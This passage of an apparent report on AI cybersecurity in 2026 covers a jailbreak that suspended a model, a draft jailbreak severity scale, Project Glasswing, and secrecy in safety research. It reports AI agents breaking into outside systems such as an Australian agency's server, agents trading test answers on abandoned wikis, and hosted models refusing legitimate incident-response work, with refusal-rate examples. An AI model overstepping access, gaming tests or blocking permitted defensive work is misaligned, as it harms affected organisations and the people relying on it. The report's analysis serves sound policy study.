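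It is unclear what evidence Anthropic had by then. The company said that the order cited national security but gave no specific details. Yet its early response also described the demonstration as a narrow jailbreak that had turned up known, minor software flaws, so it had evidently seen or heard about some of the evidence. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it had spent the past two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. The joint review therefore came after the order, but Anthropic did not say when it first received the report.

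The accounts also conflict on what Amazon had found. Sources told Axios that the researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Anthropic maintains that the method exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It says Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. It says many of the less capable models it gave the same work to found the same vulnerabilities. It names eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration, all weaker than Fable, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model.

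Anthropic badly wanted this result, and it published the models' names but not the number of attempts or the outputs. But officials had the report and could have repeated the comparison, and they lifted the order on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement is consistent with either a mistaken order or a real problem that Anthropic had repaired.

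The public had no access to Fable from 12 June to 1 July. Some American organisations doing defensive security work got Mythos back after 26 June, and foreign partners waited longer. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, which blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so programmers' work is still disrupted even though Fable is back. The filter's main benefit may have been to get the model back online, because it prevents very little harm if Anthropic is right that the method allowed only routine defensive work.

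Better sharing might have avoided this. If Amazon went to officials without first telling Anthropic, it skipped the company best placed to check the finding. Running a few prompts through eight other models need not take long, and officials who had the results on Friday would have been deciding about a much smaller problem. But they faced a three-day-old model with exceptional hacking skills, and Amazon's report might have been the first sign of a universal jailbreak, so a pause of a few days to check it would have been easy to defend. Nearly three weeks is harder to justify unless officials had other evidence. The public can't tell whether they did, because the order gave no details.

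### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Nobody involved had an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | A jailbreak scores low if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Weaker models or public tools can do the same |
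| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work for? | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI does it take to turn it into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the method? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

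The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the method that took Fable offline would probably score zero too.

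Comparing a model with other tools is a sensible way to decide whether to suspend it, since an attacker can switch to another. The comparison is less useful for judging how much danger people are in, because the same jailbreak gets a lower score as weaker models improve, even though attackers can then do more with any of them.

The discoverability score also gives rather a lot of credit for confidentiality. In the exposure model, the danger of a secret flaw depends on how soon somebody else finds it. A reporter's silence doesn't slow rediscovery, but under the draft it can reduce the score to zero. Anthropic does give the full score to methods so easy to find that they are effectively public. The difficult cases are those in between, where a company that wants a low rating could cite the reporter's silence to justify it.

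### Tens of thousands of unpublished incidents

The Hugging Face intrusion was one of many cases. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many were not yet public, and most had caused no known harm. The total included failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave, but other incidents had happened in the real world.

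A total like this is easy to misread. Mother Jones summarised the same story as though all the incidents had come from safety tests, which leaves out the incidents outside testing that matter most to the public. The total also depends on how much testing the companies do. They carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and misbehaviour in 1% of two million runs would produce 20,000 incidents. A count of the incidents that affected people outside the company, sorted by severity, would be far more useful and would give attackers almost no useful information.

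OpenAI has released some of this information. It published six cases on 16 September and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders also found cases. After Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had been trading test answers on an abandoned German wiki, volunteers soon discovered more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

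OpenAI took almost three months to tell an Australian government agency that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its systems. On 19 June, the agent was researching public spending on skin medicines when it broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September. OpenAI therefore took about 54 days to learn of the break-in and another 29 to tell the agency.

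During those 29 days, the agency had no warning of a flaw that would let an outsider run commands on its server. If attackers needed ten months on average to find it, the exposure model gives about a 9% chance that one found it in that time. The chance may have been higher, since an agent had found the flaw while looking up prescription costs. There is no public evidence that anyone else exploited it.

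The delays continued after the email was sent. It went to an address for public tip-offs, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI has apologised for its response.

The six cases OpenAI published on 16 September did not include this one. OpenAI's policy puts incidents involving other organisations on a slower track for security reasons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying public disclosure was reasonable because the agency was still checking the flaw that week, but the policy does not explain why OpenAI told the agency nothing for a month.

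### The limits of case reports

The alert of 27 June looks like an obvious warning now that we know what happened two weeks later. We can't judge whether the on-call staff made a bad decision without knowing how many similar alerts had proved harmless. If most of the incidents in the backlog really were harmless, stopping every test at the first odd behaviour would prevent a lot of useful testing. The case for acting is stronger for 5 July, when agents had already taken control of a service and OpenAI had shut it down.

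Much of the evidence also comes from the companies involved. OpenAI's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" is fairly believable because it is embarrassing, but OpenAI still chose which signals to describe. Anthropic's comparison of Fable with weaker models serves Anthropic's interests. The Australian dates are easier to trust because the government had to give parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, some of which embarrassed the government too. Similar records may emerge in the Hugging Face case because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

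The largest gap is that nobody keeps a record of disclosures that prevented harm. On 6 July OpenAI told the maker of a software service it uses internally about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Other companies use the same software, so the report may have prevented break-ins elsewhere. In October OpenAI disclosed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool built into a lot of web software. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had known that the problem was a security risk, and no new version was released until after OpenAI's report. No inquiry will count the attacks that this prevented, or the cases where companies withheld information and nobody was harmed.

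## What do defenders lose when the best tools are kept from them?

AI developers can withhold tools as well as information. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. Most defenders did not get it, and some also found that the models they could use refused to help with security work.

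### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven organisations joined the company at the launch, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access to the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The partners were to look for flaws in their own products and the open-source code they relied on, and to fix them before attackers had a comparable model.

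The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to a progress report also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

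Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software. Anthropic searches open-source projects itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
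| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. In May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because it was still early in the 90-day disclosure period. Six months later, timing is a weaker explanation for the low patch rate, although new reports keep arriving and Anthropic may miss fixes that projects don't announce.

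Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it is short of people. It therefore knows about dangers that the maintainers don't, though it isn't trying to keep them secret.

Volunteers who maintain open-source code may need people to check reports and write patches more than they need a better tool for finding flaws. Companies fixing their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic had released generally. Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were.

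### The confidentiality terms

Anthropic said at the launch that partners would share information with each other as far as they could, and that it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. A hospital outside the programme would have had to wait for that report, or for a patch.

When Anthropic loosened the partners' confidentiality terms in May, its spokesperson said there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement and that the partners had asked for confidentiality at the start, according to ITPro. Such a request is plausible, since a company that has just found hundreds of serious flaws in its own product doesn't want another partner talking about them. But the same terms could stop a partner from telling outsiders something useful, such as a good way to sort real flaws from false alarms. No public account describes a warning that the terms delayed,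 so it is unknown how much they harmed defenders in those first weeks.

### The case for a head start

Restricting access makes the most sense for software that everyone shares. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small clinic gets the repair without using Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose its partners partly on this basis. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

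Attackers would have gained a lot from the model too. It turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model, according to *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. *The Oracle's Gambit* favoured giving defenders a head start for this kind of upgrade.

It is less clear how long the lead lasted. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for cyber skills, they would have caught up between August and early November 2026. By then open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The lead may also have been smaller from the start than it looked. According to Schneier's essay, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public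 models, though a flaw is easier to find once somebody has announced it.

### Who was left out

Microsoft's patches don't help a small clinic if the flaw is in an appointment system that a local contractor wrote, or in the way the clinic set up its network. Someone has to examine each of those systems, and the first 50 or so partners would not have done that.

When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme in June, it acknowledged that the power, water and healthcare industries had been poorly represented at first. The new members came from more than 15 countries, and ITWeb reports that the programme's members include NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. But Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If that means 200,000, about one in a thousand had access.

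Anthropic decided which organisations got access. Organisations spent two months lobbying it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In his essay, Schneier calls the company's restraint responsible but objects to a private firm deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure get protection first. If Anthropic overlooks the software that runs a hospital, the patients suffer the consequences of a choice they had no say in.

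The essay also points out a weakness in starting with the biggest vendors. Models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They are probably worse at checking medical devices, industrial controls or regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could make up for the model's weakness there, while the engineers who defend those systems might not have the model at all.

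Without calling for the model to be released to everyone, Schneier asks developers to share as much data as possible, including overall performance figures, and to accept independent audits and offer paid access to academic and civil-society researchers. Such data was missing in April, when outsiders couldn't tell how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms. Anthropic's November figures partly fill that gap, since outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. But they had reviewed only a sixth of the total, and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, so the rest may include a higher share of false alarms.

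Foreign defenders also object to depending on other countries' models. In December the Chinese state newspaper Global Times argued that if finding and fixing flaws depends on a few foreign models, other people decide when a country can defend itself. It reported that many Chinese firms have only restricted access to the leading models, and that asking those models about security can trigger an identity check or an account suspension. The article argues for Chinese models and standards, so the newspaper has an interest in making the dependence sound severe. Chinese users of Windows and Linux still receive the patches that Glasswing produces. The complaint is much stronger for software used mainly in China, which Glasswing partners have little reason to examine.

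### OpenAI's Daybreak

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked applicants' identities and then relaxed some safeguards for them. A small group of organisations got more permissive models. In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a set of security tools and access levels. CyberScoop described three levels: the standard GPT-5.5, a version with fewer obstacles for approved defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under tighter controls.

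An independent researcher could apply for Daybreak's middle level, whereas Glasswing was for organisations with important software. But OpenAI still decides whom to approve, and the most capable tools go to the fewest people. Anthropic has since come closer to OpenAI's approach. In October it opened a wider programme to applicants and moved the Glasswing members to its highest level of access.

OpenAI also focuses more on repairs. Its open-source project, Patch the Planet, sends maintainers tested patches along with its findings. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers accepted. That is about one accepted patch for every four issues, compared with one patch for every eight reports in Anthropic's count. The two companies count different things, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI's method works better, but an overworked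 volunteer would plausibly prefer a patch to another report. OpenAI is also offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and similar defenders.

### The refusals at Hugging Face

Even defenders who have access to a capable model can find that it won't help. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team had to use its log to work out what the agents had touched. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, much of the log was clutter, including the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software.

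Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze the log, and first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The requests contained the attacker's real commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. They used it to reconstruct the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's machines, this analysis also didn't send the stolen credentials in the log to another company.

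Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was giving feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. The company didn't name the models that refused or say how much time it lost. OpenAI was running the attacking agents with reduced refusals for its test, so they didn't have the same trouble.

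Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who said that responders can't have tools refusing to examine malicious code or "getting your account flagged" during an attack. His view calls for some caution because his business depends on open models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. That is reasonable for reading a log but would be a poor rule for building attacks, because American models may be much better at it.

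Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that if the United States had already banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused, and American policy would have stopped an American company from defending itself. This assumes that no other open-weight model could have done the job, and Hugging Face doesn't say whether it tried one. Still, a ban would have denied the company a model that worked during the attack.

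A smaller organization might have been worse off than Hugging Face, which has its own powerful computers and people who know how to run large models on them. A regional hospital would probably have neither, and would have to read the log by hand or pay someone else to do it.

### Why safeguards refuse defenders

Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5 model should allow harmless uses such as log analysis, incident response and taking malicious software apart. The company prohibits help with setting up the hidden channels attackers use to control hacked computers. But the log of a real attack contains commands from those channels, so a responder may submit much the same text as an attacker. A filter often can't tell from the text who is asking or why.

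Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users. The larger margin means the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests. It also weakens some jailbreaks, because a method that gets only slightly past the classifier may unlock only harmless requests that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution.

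Most people who ask about security aren't attackers, so a small rate of mistakes can affect many defenders. In this invented example, 100,000 people each send one security request, and 100 of them are attackers:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped | 80 | 95 |
| Share of defenders refused | 1% | 10% |
| Defenders refused | 999 | 9,990 |
| Defenders refused per attacker stopped | about 12 | about 105 |

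Stopping the last few attackers means refusing many more defenders per attacker than average. Widening the margin stops 15 more attackers and refuses 8,991 more defenders, or about 600 for each extra attacker stopped.

The refusals could still be worthwhile if one of the 15 attackers would have shut down a hospital. Many of the refused defenders would lose little, since Fable passes blocked requests to an older model that may do the job nearly as well. But if every hosted model refuses to analyze a responder's log, the responder could lose hours while the intruder is still active. Some of the 15 attackers would also switch to an open-weight model, so the refusals would only delay them.

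Developers can reduce wrongful refusals by making the classifier more accurate or by finding out who is asking. Anthropic has already updated Fable's biology classifier so it blocks many fewer harmless requests than at launch. In the invented example, if four-fifths of the defenders prove who they are and get the narrow margin while everyone else keeps the wide one, refusals fall from 9,990 to about 2,800. The company still stops 95 attackers, provided none of them gets verified.

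### What verified defenders get now

Both companies now offer several levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, study of malicious software and checking flaws; decision usually due in two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them; decision due in two weeks, but currently slower |
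| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids; reviewed with the US government, with no target date |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models, but generally not the newest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing with fewer refusals, including on the newest models |

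These programmes are much broader than Glasswing was in April. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) accepts volunteer maintainers and independent researchers at its first level, including for Mythos models. OpenAI accepts individuals for Blue but not for Red, so an independent researcher normally gets standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship.

Anthropic has also started giving people the results of a powerful model without letting them control it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos works in the background and the customer receives only a patch or a security alert, so the customer can't ask it to write an attack. This could help a hospital that would never qualify for direct access, if its security supplier offers such a product. But a fixed product is less useful to a responder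 who has to investigate something new.

The evidence on refusals is thin. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published the same day, gave results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous cyber model.

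The highest level of access makes a large difference for people whose job is to simulate attacks. OpenAI designed Blue for work such as incident response, which the test didn't measure, so the 2.0% doesn't show that Blue is useless. Both companies warn that approved users may still have requests refused.

*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a security researcher who asked Claude in April about new settings in a common programming tool and got a notice about prohibited cyber content. But verification can be quick. Another researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), was refused in the morning while studying a worm and had Anthropic's approval by the afternoon. One fast approval doesn't show what most applicants experience, and Anthropic has since changed the programme.

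Even two days would have been too long for Hugging Face, because the intruder moved through its systems over a weekend. OpenAI had offered trusted access since February but admitted Hugging Face only after the attack. Neither company has said whether Hugging Face had applied earlier. Defenders need to enrol before an attack, and many small organisations won't think to do so. SANS goes further and says that applying for an exception is no substitute for a model the team has already tested.

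Anthropic's terms could also cause trouble for responders. They require most verified users to let the company keep their data so it can watch for misuse, while Hugging Face was glad that the stolen credentials in its log never left its own machines. A security firm working for a client needs a separate approval, which takes about a week, so a hospital that calls in outside experts during an attack will depend on whether those experts already have it.

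Neither company has published how often its models still refuse verified responders who submit the log of a real attack. Both companies could measure this by running logs from past incidents through their models, with and without verified access, and counting the refusals.

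## Should a developer share its safety research with competitors and rival states?

AI developers also keep some of their safety methods private. Suppose the company with the poison flaw fixes it by training a filter that catches the original request and most rewordings of it, and a competitor's chatbot has the same flaw. If the company explains how it built the filter, the competitor might protect its users within days. Otherwise, those users stay exposed while the competitor develops its own fix.

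### How much safety work stays unpublished

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of their safety research they publish. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from public statements and from current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All of these accounts are anecdotes, and most date from 2025.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Much of that work dealt with practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI had published most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Both could be right, since they were describing different kinds of work. But Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, and a former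 policy researcher said it was much harder to publish research that raised a problem without offering a solution.

The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Anthropic's researchers described more freedom to publish. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything.

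Much of this silence is probably harmless. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a team under pressure to make the next model safe may not have the time. Some of the work is small engineering improvements that nobody thinks are worth a paper. The essay's author suspects that such causes explain most unpublished safety research, but also lists strategic ones. A company may want to be the only one with a safe product, or to be ready before its competitors when regulation tightens. It may also have found a safeguard that works but costs too much to run, and not want to be asked why it isn't using it.

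These causes call for different remedies. A company short of time could publish rough notes instead of finished papers. It would still withhold the costly safeguard, because it gains from keeping it secret. Lack of time also doesn't easily explain an embargo that applies only to strategic papers, although the DeepMind rule covers generative AI in general and may delay few safety papers.

### What the secrecy costs

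If five companies each spend a year building the same filter, they duplicate four years of work. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, so they may repeat that work or neglect an important problem because they assume a company is working on it.

Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem. In a 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies treated their safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. One interviewee thought it was crazy how many cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data.

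Some duplication is useful, though. Filters that companies build separately probably have different weaknesses, whereas one jailbreak might get past every chatbot that used the same filter. The essay adds that a company understands a method better if it had to develop the method itself, and that this work leaves the company less time to make its models more capable. But companies can't choose a sensible amount of duplication if they don't know what the others have done.

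The more serious harm is to the users of whichever company has the weaker defence. A competitor's better method does not protect them, and they usually have no way of knowing it exists.

Secrecy also makes a company's claims hard to check. Outsiders who don't know how Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 works can check its success rate only by attacking it, which may get them banned. Publication would help, but the essay suggests that auditors could instead see a company's unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This could give the public a check on the company's safeguards without giving competitors the methods.

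### Attackers and customers

Attackers can study a published defence. Swire gave the example of a hidden pit, which works only on people who haven't heard about it, and Shevlane and Dafoe made a similar point about fake news detectors. This is a good reason not to publish a filter's exact settings or training examples. It is a weaker reason not to explain the general approach, and a still weaker reason not to tell another developer in confidence, since that developer also wants to keep attackers out.

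AI models may also learn from published safety research. The essay cites Alex Turner's worry that a model trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI may come to behave that way. Turner suggests filtering the training data and doesn't think people should stop sharing their opinions.

Companies can also argue that the competitive advantage from better safeguards pays for the research. A bank choosing a model to handle its accounts will pay more for one that doesn't delete files or leak data, and the developer has less reason to invest in safety research if every competitor gets the results for free.

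A reader of the essay pointed out that this argument fails for catastrophic risks. If a developer reduces the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, everyone benefits, so a customer has little reason to pay extra for it. Exclusive methods can therefore earn money by preventing everyday failures, but they earn much less by preventing catastrophes, where sharing matters most. The essay's author replied that everyday failures and catastrophic ones are hard to separate. A model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks is a nuisance to the customer and a warning of something worse. The commercial argument still partly applies to methods that prevent this kind of behavior.

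### MIRI's policy of secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very advanced AI under human control, made the fullest case for keeping safety research secret because it can make AI more capable. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety.

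Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain when publishing MIRI's discoveries might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but researchers relied on it when they invented the machine-learning systems that can. He thought MIRI should spread discoveries like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but that publishing ones like probability theory might speed up dangerous AI. He found it very difficult to tell which kind a new idea was, so he favoured long delays.

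The policy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in meetings they knew would stay private. Soares added that early results were too confused to be much use to anyone else.

Soares acknowledged that MIRI's policy of withholding results would make it harder to recruit researchers and raise money. MIRI would also get less criticism from outsiders and do less to speed up other people's safety work. The longer it withheld a result, the more likely someone else was to spend time rediscovering it. Soares still expected the policy to make MIRI's own research faster overall.

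The argument applies best to basic theory, whose uses nobody can foresee. It is much weaker for a filter that blocks requests about poison, because a developer can measure how the filter affects the model's other abilities. Soares conceded that the worry mattered less if very advanced AI was close, because new theory would have little time to influence how people built it. People who now expect such AI within a few years therefore have less reason to accept the argument than he had in 2018.

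Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said MIRI's secrecy policy would at least generate data about its own consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). Outsiders have learned little from it. The new research was MIRI's main focus from 2017 to 2020. After several years of reorienting, MIRI announced in 2024 that policy and communications had become its top priority. People who never saw the results can't tell from this change of direction whether secrecy slowed the research, whether the ideas would have failed anyway, or whether the policy kept anything dangerous from spreading.

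### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Companies can share a method with each other without publishing it. The main arrangement for this belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of them signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what it covers:

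| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, and corrupted training data |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods and signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Skill at cyberattacks or at making biological weapons, and the ability to act without human control |

A company that receives information may use it only for nine safety and security purposes, including better safeguards, model evaluations and safety research. That limit is probably hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns something useful from a competitor can't forget it when working on the next product.

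All three categories cover dangers rather than defences, a gap that *On closed-door AI safety research* noticed in 2025. In practice, the members seem to have shared more than the categories cover. The Forum wrote in a February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". It said they had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends.

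The agreement could get around the consent rule in Anthropic's biological bounty, because Anthropic itself can warn Google about a tester's jailbreak through the Forum. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic does this. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples and doesn't say how many warnings have been sent. All four developers in the Irregular case were members. They may have shared their findings privately, but if so, the public didn't benefit until September.

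SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members of the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other AI companies and is exploring what it could share with governments. It opposes rules that would automatically require a company to report a problem to a regulator if it told a competitor about it, because companies would then tell each other less. That is probably true, but without such rules, six companies may know about a serious danger while the officials responsible for public safety do not.

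The best-documented use of the Forum in 2026 was against model copying. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, against the terms of service, to give it some of the stronger model's abilities. Chinese state media called the report evidence of American anxiety about China's progress, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026).

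The companies have an obvious commercial interest in stopping others from copying their models. The Forum's director told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) that copying is also a safety risk, because it transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, and anyone can misuse the copy if whoever made it releases it openly. The episode shows that competitors can exchange sensitive information quickly when all of them are losing money, but it is weak evidence that they would share a safeguard that one of them had paid for.

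### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Sharing a jailbreak or a filter doesn't obviously do this, because each company remains free to sell what it likes. Sharing test results for an unreleased model is riskier, because a competitor could learn from them what is coming and when. The Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers defining what the members could share, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In June 2026, Meserole asked for clear official guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows, especially on distillation.

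On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued the four companies in California, according to Huamani's (2026) *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would give subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

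Amodei had anticipated this difficulty and asked the government in the essay for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. As Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including both of these remarks.

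The lawsuit is about the pace of development, so sharing a filter could still be legal even if the subscribers win. But a company lawyer who has seen a request for permission used as evidence may advise engineers to tell competitors less about any subject. Clear guidance that protected the exchange of information about flaws and safeguards, but not release dates or prices, would remove much of the fear of sharing safety information without settling whether companies may agree to slow down.

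There are good reasons to keep any waiver narrow. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could let the leading companies set the rules for everyone else. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks, but OpenAI's policy chief gave no details. If the three companies share safeguards only among themselves, their smaller competitors will look less safe partly because they were left out.

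### What rival states could share

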